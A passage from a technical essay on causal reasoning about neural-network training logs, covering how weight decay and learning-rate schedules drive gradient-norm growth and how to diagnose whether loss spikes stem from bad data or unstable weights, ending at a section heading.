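Defazio first trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a constant learning rate. The layers began with different ratios of gradient norm to weight norm, but the ratios soon converged on the predicted balance point and stayed there. He then used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. The ratios followed the moving balance point for most of the run. Near the end, the balance point rose fastest, and the ratios rose sharply too but lagged behind it, because the low learning rate slowed changes in the weights' length.

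His language model had 120 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens with a cosine schedule. Its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. Runs of 10 billion tokens, a common length for comparing optimizers, were too short to show the effect.

Defazio's correction multiplies the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its maximum:

λₜ = λ · ηₜ/η_max

The learning rate then cancels out of the balance, and the ratio should stay at √(2λ/η_max) for the whole run. Defazio calls the AdamW version of this correction AdamC. It removed most of the rise in gradient norm during the second half of the language-model run, kept the weight norm much steadier, and gave a notably lower loss. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation in a log, because Defazio changed the weight decay and the gradient norm changed as a result. The difference in loss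 is harder to attribute to the correction, because he tuned the learning rate separately for the two optimizers. On ResNet-50 the correction removed the sharp rise at the end, but a slow rise over the whole run remained, so something else was also raising the norm.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports the same pattern in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. Weights in the attention layers grew during warmup (the initial period when the learning rate increases) and shrank as the learning rate fell. Their gradients grew late in training.

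The gradient norm can also rise without any decay in the learning rate. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, studied a method that replaces the decaying schedule with a running average of the weights. The gradient norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but stayed flatter with 0.002. In the same comparison, the gradient norm under ordinary AdamW with a linearly decaying learning rate changed by only 25% after warmup. Defazio attributes the rise to the geometry of averaging. If weight decay holds the weights on a sphere, the average of several points on the sphere lies inside it, so the averaged weights have a smaller norm and their gradients a larger one. On this account, the gradient norm rises because the weights shrink, and averaging can shrink them just as a falling learning rate can.

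### One adjustment, two wrong answers

The analyst's problem has this causal graph, which leaves out the weights that carry the effects from earlier steps:

- learning rate → gradient norm ← batch difficulty → loss
- learning rate → loss
- weight decay → gradient norm
- weight decay → loss

With AdamW and no clipping, the causal graph needs no arrow from gradient norm to loss, and two experiments support this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* compared a run with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2 to a run with 0.004 and 0.1. The attention weights in the second run had about twice the norm, which implies about half the gradient norm, yet the two loss curves nearly overlapped. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) applied AdamC to a transformer-based image classifier. The gradient norm became steadier, but accuracy after 300 epochs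 was almost the same, at 79.70% compared with 79.73% for AdamW.

Weight decay can affect the loss without changing the size of the gradient. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, used Defazio's rule with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a fixed size regardless of gradient size. The largest model, with about 930 million parameters, reached the same validation loss in about 30% fewer steps. Apte points out that Defazio's original reason for the rule, countering the growth of gradient norms, does not apply to such an optimizer.

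Now let X in the linear model be the logarithm of the learning rate, M the gradient norm, U batch difficulty and Y the loss. M has no effect on Y here, so b = 0 and the adjusted coefficient of X is c − adu/(u² + s²). The balance formula implies that learning rate and weight decay move the logarithm of the gradient norm by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a is −1 for the learning rate and +1 for weight decay in suitable units. Set u = d = s = 1. All numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

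| Setting, in logarithms | Effect on gradient norm (a) | True effect on loss (c) | Estimate after adjusting for gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight decay, early in the run | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight decay, late in the run | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first row, lowering the learning rate by one unit lowers the loss by 1, but the analyst reports 1.5. A learning rate one unit below average should raise the gradient norm by one unit. If the norm is average at such a step, something else must have lowered it, and the regression splits that reduction equally between an easy batch and noise. An easy batch also has a lower loss, so the estimated effect of the learning rate includes 0.5 that is due to the batch, which overstates the benefit of learning rate decay by half.

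Adjusting for gradient norm also hides a real effect of weight decay. Strong weight decay should also raise the norm, so a step with strong decay and an average norm probably had an easy batch. The easy batch lowers the loss by 0.5, which exactly cancels the harm from the weight decay, so the analyst concludes that weight decay makes no difference.

The table has two rows for weight decay because its effect on loss can change sign during a run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* compares training with and without weight decay on the same learning-rate schedule. The run with weight decay had higher loss at first and lower loss at the end. With the invented numbers, adjusting for gradient norm would reduce the estimated early increase in loss to zero and double the estimated later decrease.

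The two errors cancel if someone raises both settings together. Early in the run, adding one unit to the logarithm of each raises the loss by 1.5, and the adjusted estimates also sum to 1.5. The gradient norm does not respond to this joint change, so holding it fixed introduces no bias. The error is largest when someone raises one setting and lowers the other. The pair of runs with nearly identical loss curves suggests that the two settings had about equal effects in those runs. If both true effects were 1, the adjusted estimates would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the analyst would expect different losses from runs that had the same loss.

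Smoothing the log over many steps reduces the variance of batch difficulty, but if it reduces the other noise in the gradient norm by the same factor, the bias stays the same.

The graph also omits the length of the weights, which may matter in real runs. An update of a given size turns shorter weights further, so their length can affect the loss even under AdamW. Defazio treats a rising gradient norm as a sign that the effective learning rate, meaning how far each update turns the weights, is rising. The gradient norm is then both a collider and a descendant of a mediator, so adjusting for it also removes part of the learning rate's effect on the loss through the length of the weights.

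### Runs in which the norm did not climb at the end

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Its learning rate followed a cosine schedule from a peak of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to a floor of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, with a weight decay of 0.05. By Defazio's account, this long run should have been a good candidate for a late rise in gradient norm. Spikes aside, the gradient norm drifted upwards until about halfway through training and then fell, though it stayed above its initial level. The developers say this is not standard behavior, cite Defazio's analysis and leave the question open. The parameter norm peaked near step 200,000 of 1.25 million and then drifted downwards. Gradients and weights therefore both shrank in the second half, which is the opposite of what the mechanism alone predicts.

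The slow response of the weights explains part of this. With AdamW, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and updates at right angles to the weights can only lengthen them. The sum of ηλ over part of a run therefore limits how much the weights can shrink in that time. For K2-V2's schedule, the limit in the last quarter of the run is about 12%, which could raise the gradient norm by about 14%. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold would raise the gradient norm tenfold once weight decay and the updates balanced, but the weights had no time to get near that balance, so a sharp climb at the end was hardly possible. Over the whole second half, however, weight decay could have shortened the weights by more than half, so slowness alone does not explain why the gradient norm fell.

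The same arithmetic explains a second exception. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B*, trained a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters and cut the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The gradient norm stayed near 0.10 apart from brief jumps. The run had only 20,000 steps. If its weight decay of 0.1 worked as in AdamW, it could have shortened the weights by only about 2% in the last quarter, so the mechanism predicts a flat norm. For Defazio's 120-million-parameter model at the lowest learning rate he tried, the limit on this shortening is about 39% in a 200-billion-token run and 2% in a 10-billion-token run, which fits his report that the short runs showed no late climb.

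Something else must explain K2-V2's falling norm, and several assumptions behind the balance may not hold. The formula describes weights that feed directly into a normalization layer, but the logged norm covers all parameters, including the output layer. Even inside a transformer, most weights don't feed directly into a normalization layer, though Defazio treated every linear layer except the last as if it did. The gradient also depends on the direction of the weights, so it can shrink if training moves them to a region where the loss is less steep or gradients vary less between batches. K2-V2's published curve of the global norm isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

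The right-angle argument is also in dispute. Chou changed AdamW so that the part of each update at right angles to the weights no longer contributed to the weight norm. An image classifier trained this way reached 77.15% accuracy, compared with 77.45% under standard AdamW, and its weight and gradient norms hardly changed. Chou derives the same proportionality between weight norm and √(η/λ) from the simpler assumption that updates eventually become independent of the weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes that random gradients are at right angles to the weights on average even without normalization. It adds that the simple equation does not predict weight norms accurately in practice, because Adam's running average may lag behind changes in gradient size.

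A steady balance may not exist. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* solves a small normalized model exactly and finds that its balance point is unstable. With constant learning rate and weight decay, small departures from that point grow and the system keeps oscillating. Defazio's ResNet-50 ratios did settle, but Chou found that a classifier trained with AdamC did not seem to have reached a steady state after 300 epochs.

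Because of these exceptions, the analyst can't assume the direction of the bias. If the learning rate had no effect on the gradient norm, adjusting for the norm would leave the estimate at the true value of 1. If lowering the learning rate lowered the norm (a = +1), the estimate would be 0.5 and she would understate the benefit of decay. She can't tell from K2-V2's curve which case applies, because the norm may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the learning rate.

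### Separating the learning rate from the passage of time

Leaving the gradient norm out of the regression removes the collider bias, but an analysis of a single run still can't isolate the effect of the learning rate. After warmup, a cosine schedule determines the learning rate at each step. The loss also falls because the model has seen more data, so the effect of a lower learning rate can't be separated from that of a later step. Analysts need runs with different schedules. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* provides this kind of comparison by tracking gradient norms across several schedules for each of its optimizers. *K2-Horizon* provides a weaker one. Six of its runs held a constant peak learning rate, but the cosine run trained a model with only 0.9 billion parameters, so size and schedule changed together.

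Another option is to branch from one checkpoint, keeping the learning rate in one copy and cutting it in the other. *K2-V2* includes a small experiment of this kind near the end of training, comparing a learning rate that continued towards zero with one held at 1% of its peak. The parameter norm flattened in the first branch and kept shrinking in the second. The developers suspect that the smallest learning rates ran into the limits of numerical precision, although a lower learning rate would slow the shrinkage anyway.

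If both branches also receive the same batches in the same order, easy and hard batches fall at the same steps in both. The difference in loss at each step then estimates the effect of the learning rate without adjusting for the gradient norm.

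## Loss spikes and the choice between bad data and unstable weights

When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers want to know whether unusual data or an unstable model was to blame. An obvious way to find out is to collect every step on which the loss spiked and sort them, with odd batches in one pile and signs of a fragile model in the other. But a spike is an effect of both causes, so the collection is a sample filtered on a collider:

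- bad data(t) → loss(t) ← unstable weights(t)
- loss(t) → spike flag(t)
- earlier batches and optimizer state → unstable weights(t)

"Bad data" here means text that is odd regardless of the model, such as one word repeated for pages. "Unstable weights" means a state of the weights and optimizer in which an ordinary batch can raise the loss. If the data order is random, the two are independent at any given step, but they are usually dependent when only steps with loss spikes are considered.

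### How the causes combine

Suppose that bad data and unstable weights each occur on 10% of steps, independently of each other, and that the loss spikes only when at least one is present, and always then. (All numbers in this subsection are invented for illustration.) Out of 100,000 steps, 19,000 spike: 9,000 with bad data only, 9,000 with unstable weights only, and 1,000 with both. Every spike without bad data has unstable weights, compared with 10% of the spikes with bad data. The two causes are uncorrelated in the full log, but among spikes their correlation is −0.9.

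When diagnosing a single spike, it is sound to infer from a clean batch that the weights must have been unstable. But it is a mistake to read the −0.9 as a fact about training, for example, that odd text tends to arrive when the weights are stable.

Now suppose that each cause multiplies the risk of a spike by ten, so the risk is 0.1% with neither cause, 1% with one and 10% with both. The same 100,000 steps now contain 361 spikes. Unstable weights are present in 90 of the 171 spikes without bad data and in 100 of the 190 with it, which is 53% in each case. The two causes are therefore not associated among spikes, and the engineer can no longer infer anything about the weights from a clean batch.

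The odds-ratio formula of Nguyen and colleagues, p₀₀p₁₁/(p₁₀p₀₁), explains the difference, where each p is now the risk of a spike. The ratio is 1 when the risk with both causes present equals what multiplying their separate effects predicts, below 1 when the risk is lower than that, and above 1 when it is higher.

| How the causes combine | Risk with neither, one, both | Unstable weights among spikes without bad data | Unstable weights among spikes with bad data | Odds ratio |
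|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Risks add | 0.1%, 1%, 1.9% | 53% | 17% | 0.19 |
| Risks multiply | 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 53% | 53% | 1 |
| Only the pair raises the risk | 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% | 10% | 92% | 100 |

If either bad data or unstable weights can cause a loss spike alone, bad data is enough to explain a spike, so unstable weights are no more common among spikes with bad data than in training overall. But if a spike usually requires both, finding one makes the other likely.

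An engineer who trusts that the causes are independent could use the odds ratio among spikes to learn how they combine. To learn whether either cause matters, she also needs the steps that did not spike, because the ratio is also 1 when neither has any effect. In the multiplied-risk example, 53% of spikes have bad data, compared with 10% of other steps, and the risk of a spike is 1.9% with bad data and 0.19% without. She can therefore recover the tenfold effect of bad data from the full log if the data order is random and she defines "bad" without using the model's own loss, but nothing randomizes the weights in the same way.

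### Changing the data

The OLMo 2 team, which developed a family of open language models, started with the sorting method. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that many batches with spikes contained long runs of a repeated phrase. The team then found the same sequences in batches without spikes. A sequence could also set off a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or in one data order but not after reshuffling.

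So they intervened by having their training program detect sequences with 32 or more repeats of a span of 1 to 13 tokens and leave them out of the loss. The gradient norm had clearly fewer spikes than in a run without this filter, though some remained. Repeated text is therefore a cause of spikes in the gradient norm, at least in that pair of runs, and whether it has an effect depends on the state of the model. This is closer to the bottom rows of the table than to the top one.

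The data pipeline sometimes creates a natural experiment. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of a language model's training to sequences with little variety, such as a single token filling the whole context. It also describes sixteen regular downward spikes in each training phase. The developers had sorted examples by a hash of their text, which put duplicates at about the same position in each of the sixteen parts of a phase. The sort fixed those positions before training began, so the weights can't have determined when the downward spikes occurred.

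Removing data only after it produces an extreme loss has worked less well. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained small language models at unusually high learning rates to provoke spikes. They first studied fast spikes, which rise abruptly and then recover. One rule skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored an earlier optimizer state, but more spikes soon followed. Masking just 0.2% of tokens, chosen for their extreme losses, removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well.

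Both rules select data by its loss, which is the collider. A token with an extreme loss may be ordinary text that the model handles badly in its current state. In one of their examples, the model's worst prediction on held-out text at the peak of a spike came after the word fragment "Command", where it had to continue with "ery" to complete the rare but legitimate word "Commandery". The loss was 610 nats (units of prediction error), while guessing evenly among all 50,260 tokens would have given a loss of 10.8. When they replaced "Command" with a comma and left the weights unchanged, the loss dropped to 12.7.

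### Changing the model or the optimizer

In the same study, Chen and colleagues also changed the model while keeping the data the same. The fast spikes had occurred in models whose normalization layers only rescale activations. Many language models also multiply each normalized activation by a learnable factor, called a gain. The researchers trained five pairs of models, with the same random seed and settings within each pair, and gave one model in each pair learnable gains. All five models without gains had fast spikes, and all five with gains trained smoothly. The comparison includes every step of both runs, so it doesn't require deciding which batches were bad.

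Models with gains could still become unstable over long training, with a slow rise in loss from which they never recovered. In models with 28 million parameters, computing the output layer at higher numerical precision prevented this in all five seeds tested. Chen and colleagues caution that results from raised learning rates may not carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

Adam can cause a spike with no data at all. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, minimized the function θ²/2, which has a single parameter and no batches. For a learning rate η and a running average v of squared gradients, Adam's update of θ is stable while

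η/√v < 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

and the limit is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. As θ approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks, v falls, and η/√v climbs towards the limit even if the learning rate is small. Past the limit the gradient starts to grow, which ought to raise v and restore stability. But v is updated by

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

so it keeps falling for as long as g² is smaller than v. With β₂ = 0.99, the function crossed the limit at step 782 and v did not turn upwards until step 845. By then the loss had spiked. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated.

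Bai and colleagues tested this on language models by lowering β₂. A transformer with 10 million parameters had seven spikes at β₂ = 0.999. Before each spike, v shrank for some of the weights by almost exactly 0.1% per step, the rate at which it decays when new gradients contribute next to nothing. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 mitigated the spikes. Lower values of β₂ also made spikes less frequent in a model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the loss function probably also contributes in large models, and that they can't cleanly separate the two causes.

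A low β₂ does not always prevent spikes. Chen and colleagues' spiking models used 0.95, and so did the largest *K2-Horizon* run, which had many spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss jumped and did not recover. The developers could not trace the jumps to any particular training example, and they saw them on several kinds of hardware and with different ways of tokenizing the input. They prevented the jumps by combining a low β₂ with a different placement of the normalization layers, so the result can't be credited to β₂ alone.

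Changes to a run's settings can also cause spikes. In *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing the batch size during training, spikes were most visible where the batch size and learning rate increased. The paper attributes them to Adam's running average, which still reflected the earlier gradients. But a larger batch normally makes gradients smaller, so the old average would be too large and shorten the updates. It is more likely that the sudden rise in learning rate triggered the spikes and the slow average delayed the recovery.

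Even explanations that attribute loss spikes to the weights differ on the mechanism. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and one target, in which plain gradient descent starts on too steep a slope, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle in a flatter region. It lists as an open problem whether spikes in large training runs work this way.

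### Replaying the same data

An experiment can also keep the batch and change the weights. The best-known early example is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model from 2022. *COPUS* reports that PaLM had roughly 20 spikes, and that its developers dealt with them by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the batch that had triggered it. This remedy can't identify the cause, because skipping a batch changes both the data and the weights that follow. But Chen and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the developers also replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. Those batches alone were evidently not enough to cause a spike.

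In a more recent and messier case, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon run jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. The run then went back to step 196,000 and passed the same point without a spike, as did four later resumes from step 199,500.

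The developers call these runs replays, but in their account of the episode they don't say whether the batches were identical, or whether the four later resumes loaded the original checkpoint from step 199,500 or a new one that the replay had saved at the same step. We therefore can't conclude that the runs used the same data with different weights. If the resumes loaded a new checkpoint and the batches were identical, they would be good evidence that the original weights were the problem. If they loaded the original checkpoint, they would show that those weights could pass too, and the explanation would have to be different data, numerical variation or luck.

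If the batches were identical, something else must have differed, because an exactly repeatable computation from step 196,000 would have led to the same weights and the same spike. Large runs add up numbers across many processors, and changes in the order of addition can alter the rounding, which over 3,500 steps might be enough to lead to different weights. The one attempt in six that escaped suggests that resumes from a single checkpoint also varied.

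Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. An engineer retries until a run gets through, so the first success is partly a product of that procedure. The four later resumes are more informative. If each had still had a five-in-six chance of spiking, the chance of all four getting through would have been 1 in 1,296. But this calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and resumes from one checkpoint are nearly copies of each other.

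Spikes then returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. To get past the last of these, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. Either weights that stayed unstable for a thousand steps or a long stretch of bad data would explain this pattern. The first explanation resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that skipping batches only postponed the next spike. The repeated failures do little to distinguish the two explanations, since they all started from one saved state.

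Two smaller K2-Horizon models, with nominal sizes of 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, saw the same batch at every step, with the same learning rate and weight decay. Yet the smaller one spiked 225 times and the larger one 30 times on the trajectories that led to the final models. The data can't explain the difference in number, but it might explain when the spikes occurred. If both sets of spikes were spread evenly and independently over the 1.1 million steps, the expected number of pairs (one spike from each model) within ten steps of each other would be only about 0.13. Real spikes cluster, which raises that figure, but even a handful of such pairs would suggest that the batches mattered. Researchers could check this in the released logs.

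### What a replay can and can't settle

Sorting logged spikes means looking for patterns only among the combinations of data and weights that caused a spike. In a replay, the engineer chooses which weights to run a batch on, so the weights no longer depend on whether the batch could cause a spike on its own. She also counts the replays that don't spike. Repeating this over many batches and checkpoints estimates how often a given batch causes a spike.

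In the invented examples, the batch from each logged spike is replayed from weights that have the usual 10% chance of being unstable. If either cause alone is enough to produce a spike, 57% of the replays spike, because more than half of the batches contain bad data and bad data always causes a spike. If the causes multiply the risk, only 1.1% of the replays spike, even though bad data makes a spike ten times as likely.

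PaLM's result is therefore strong evidence against batches that always cause spikes, but it doesn't rule out batches that only make spikes more likely. In the multiplied-risk example, ordinary batches would spike 0.36% of the time, and the replayed batches would be about three times as risky. Even so, twenty replays would all finish without a spike about 80% of the time. To distinguish a modest effect of the data from none, an engineer would need hundreds of replays, plus replays of ordinary batches for comparison.

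The choice of checkpoint also matters. A checkpoint from just before the spike may already be unstable, so a second spike wouldn't show that the data was at fault. A much earlier checkpoint is a less trained model, which may respond differently to any batch. A copy of the run with a different seed avoids both problems but takes far more compute. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a system that skips the update when it detects a spike and randomly mixes the affected examples into later batches. The report attributes spikes to interactions between data and optimizer state, and a record of how often the returned examples set off another spike would help to test that claim. This would still not be an exact replay, because the examples return in batches with different examples around them.

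A complete test would run both a suspect batch and an ordinary one from the weights just before a spike, then run both again from weights that had passed the same point without a spike. Repeating this for enough spikes would estimate the four risks in the odds-ratio formula, so engineers wouldn't have to assume how the two causes combine. Swapping the weights and Adam's averages separately would show which of them makes training unstable. These tests require the saved state from just before each spike. K2-Horizon's program saved a state about every 250 steps but deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, so the required state no longer exists for most spikes.

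## Does gradient norm warn of a spike? The K2-Horizon logs

If the log warned of a spike in time, an engineer could save the state of the run just before it. The gradient norm is the obvious signal to watch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning, lists it among five signals that usually change 30 to 100 steps before the reward of a failing run collapses. *K2-Horizon* reports almost no similar warning of loss spikes in the pretraining logs of its largest model. The paper's regression addresses forecasting, and its coefficients are much harder to read as effects of the gradient norm, because the control variables are products of earlier training and because rollbacks removed many spikes from the path to the final model.

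### What counted as a spike

The developers took their spike detector from *K2-V2*, their earlier model. It compares the loss yₜ with the median mₜ over a trailing window that spans 1% of training:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

MADₜ is the median distance between the losses in the window and the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the losses are normally distributed. A few extreme losses hardly change a median, so an earlier spike doesn't hide a later one. A spike episode begins at the first step where z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

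In a single-step spike in phase 1, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012, and the detector would have reported a spike once the loss passed 0.95.

### The regression and its result

The developers modeled how the chance that a spike begins at a given step depends on the logarithm of the gradient norm in the preceding steps. They controlled for the number of recent spikes and for how long ago the run had last spiked and last restarted. They call it a "restart" when the run resumes from the latest checkpoint, which discards at most 250 steps, and a "rollback" when it rewinds further.

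Gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps. When the log gradient norm over those steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a spike would begin were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Elevations 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable, since the confidence intervals for their odds ratios included 1 (no effect).

Spikes are too rare for an odds ratio of 1.9 to make gradient norm a useful warning. Phase 1 had 83 spikes in 210,000 steps on the path to the final model, or about one in 2,500 steps. If that is roughly the rate at an ordinary gradient norm, the rate at a norm two standard deviations higher is about one in 700, so nearly every alarm at that level would be false.

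The developers also caution that the rise in gradient norm comes so close to the onset that it may be part of the spike. This is plausible because the detector can date a spike late. In the example above, the loss could have climbed from 0.89 to 0.94 without counting as a spike. If the weights became unstable three steps before the loss crossed the threshold, the gradient norm could rise on those three steps, and the rise would look like a warning in the regression even though the spike had already started. Anyone with the released logs could check this by moving each onset back to the last step with an ordinary loss and refitting the regression.

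*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) had earlier found a similarly short lead, using the size of a layer's current gradients relative to Adam's running average. In its largest image model, 14 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after this ratio jumped in the first layer. But the ratio jumped 76 times, so about 62 jumps had no loss spike after them. Looking only at what came before spikes makes a signal seem more reliable as an alarm than it would be. The advice in *What Broke & Why* has the same weakness, since it describes failed runs without reporting how often healthy runs show the same signals.

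The missing signal at 11 to 100 steps is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. For a rare event, the standard error of a standardized predictor's coefficient is at least about one divided by the square root of the number of events. With 83 spikes, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 24% above the estimated odds ratio, so the regression could easily have missed a 10% change in the odds per standard deviation. Including the spikes that rollbacks erased would reduce the 24% to about 13%.

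Adjusting for the gradient norm in the last ten steps may also have hidden what the earlier norm predicts. The developers write that earlier excursions "add nothing measurable", which suggests that they estimated the effects of all the windows together. Suppose that each standard deviation of elevation in the earlier window goes with 0.3 standard deviations (an invented number) in the last ten steps, and that the earlier norm has no other connection to spikes. In a regression without the later norm, each standard deviation of the earlier norm would multiply the odds of a spike by about 1.9^0.3, or 1.2. With the later norm included, it would multiply them by 1. An engineer who wants 50 steps' notice doesn't have the later norm yet, so the regression that matches her problem leaves it out.

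### A hidden state behind the norm and the spike

A rising gradient norm could precede a spike without contributing to it, if both come from an instability in the weights and optimizer that the log doesn't record. Bai and colleagues measured one such instability by tracking how sharply the loss curves along the gradient, after allowing for Adam's rescaling. In their small transformer, this curvature stayed above the stability limit for a sustained period before each of the seven spikes. They add that random variation between batches makes it hard to predict exactly when a spike will come.

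The gradient norm is a poor gauge of this state. Before one of the spikes, the gradient norms of some layers fell. This fits the mechanism that Bai and colleagues proposed, in which a stretch of small gradients sets off the spike. A low norm could therefore be an early sign of a spike, with a high norm appearing only later. The length of the build-up should also depend on how quickly Adam's average of squared gradients decays. When new gradients contribute almost nothing, the average takes about 700 steps to halve with Bai and colleagues' β₂ of 0.999, and about 14 with K2-Horizon's 0.95. If K2-Horizon's spikes arose in this way, most of the build-up might happen in the last few dozen steps before each spike.

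With the hidden state included, and one copy of each variable per step, the graph is:

- instability(t) → instability(t + 1)
- instability(t) and batch(t) → gradient norm(t)
- instability(t) and batch(t) → loss(t)
- loss(t) and recent losses → spike flag(t)
- spike flags up to step t → spike history(t)
- loss(t) → restart → instability(t + 1)

The list has no arrow from the gradient norm to later instability, because Adam cancels most of the gradient's overall scale and clipping acted on very few steps. Hidden instability is then a confounder, because it raises both the current norm and the chance of a spike a few steps later. The regression would show an association between the two even if rescaling every gradient would not have prevented any spikes.

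### What the spike history controls for

The number of recent spikes and the time since the last one are evidence about the hidden state. A run that has spiked three times in the past thousand steps is probably still unstable, so controlling for spike history removes part of the confounding. But past spikes are also effects of past data and, if the norm has any effect, of past gradient norms.

The invented examples in the table separate these roles. G is the earlier gradient norm, S is the spike history, and Y is the later tendency to spike. H is the hidden instability, and D is a past data shock, such as the start of a cluster of odd documents. H, D and the noise terms e and f are independent, and each has variance 1.

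| Role of spike history | Invented model | True effect of G on Y | Estimate without S | Estimate with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in for the hidden state | G = H + e; S = H + f; Y = H | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Carries the effect of the norm | G = e; S = G + f; Y = 0.5S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Links the norm to a data shock | G = H + e; S = H + D + f; Y = D | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| All of these together | G = H + e; S = G + H + D + f; Y = 0.5S + H + D | 0.50 | 1.25 | −0.40 |

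In the first row, where the norm has no effect, adjusting for spike history helps by lowering the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33. The estimate doesn't reach zero because spike history is a noisy measure of the instability.

In the second row, a high norm causes an early spike, which makes the run more likely to spike again. Spike history is a mediator, so adjusting for it removes the norm's whole effect on later spikes.

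The third row shows collider bias. The instability has passed, but odd documents are still arriving. If the run spiked recently despite a low gradient norm, the cause was probably odd data rather than instability, and more odd data means more spikes. Among steps with the same spike history, a low norm therefore predicts a spike, and a high norm appears to protect the run. The estimate would have been correct without adjusting for spike history.

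When all these roles combine, the unadjusted estimate is two and a half times too large, and the adjusted one has the wrong sign. Taking spike history from earlier steps than the outcome doesn't prevent this, because an earlier variable can still be a mediator or a collider.

Adjusting for the time since the last restart raises the same problem. A restart is usually a response to high loss, so it is another effect of instability and data. It also changes the run by restoring older weights and an older optimizer state.

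The controls are still reasonable for predicting spikes. An engineer watching a run already knows when it last spiked and when it last restarted, and she wants to know whether the gradient norm improves her prediction. The developers' regression addresses that question, and they present the result as a statement about warning. It would be a mistake to read the 1.9 as the effect of a high norm and expect tighter clipping to reduce the number of spikes, or to read the missing signal at 11 to 100 steps as proof that earlier gradients do no harm.

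### Which spikes stayed in the log

When a run resumes from a checkpoint, it leaves records of both the accepted trajectory (the chain of steps that led to the final model) and erased branches (the steps that the run later repeated). The developers counted spikes on both and scored them against the median and spread of the accepted trajectory. Phase 1 had 83 spike episodes on the accepted trajectory and 184 on erased branches, while phase 2 had 71 and 38. An analyst with only the accepted trajectory would therefore see 31% of the episodes in phase 1 and 65% in phase 2.

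*K2-Horizon* does not state which steps or branches the regression used. Its plot of the gradient norm covers all executed steps, so the regression may cover them too. In that case, it includes every spike but counts some stretches of training many times. If each of the more than forty resumes from step 200,500 ended in a spike, those spikes would make up more than a fifth of the 184 erased episodes. Treating these near-copies as independent would make the regression's confidence intervals too narrow.

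If the regression used only the accepted trajectory, it excluded spikes that had been removed by rollbacks. A loss monitor triggered many of these rollbacks. Every 30 minutes, it read the last 35 minutes of per-step losses and looked for ten consecutive steps on which every loss exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. If it found them, the run resumed from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps. Checkpoints were 250 steps apart. A looser test, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only sent a notification.

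The single-step spike to 1.07 could not have triggered the restart test, but a spike on another branch of phase 1 easily could have. It began at step 84,114, raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The monitor would have returned the run to step 84,000, but the run went back to about step 82,000, so an engineer probably chose the rollback. The accepted trajectory covers the same steps without a spike.

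The monitor therefore removes long, high spikes and leaves short ones. Half of the episodes on the accepted trajectory of phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, partly because of this selection. Spikes as they first occurred were probably longer.

The two phases may also have used different filters. The thresholds suit phase 1, where the loss averaged 0.88 near the end. In phase 2, the loss averaged 1.10 at first and still averaged 0.98 over the final thousand steps. With the same thresholds, ordinary losses in phase 2 would usually have met the first condition, and a single step above 1.2 could have triggered a restart. The developers note that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts, but they don't give separate values for phase 2.

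### When discarding spikes changes the odds ratio

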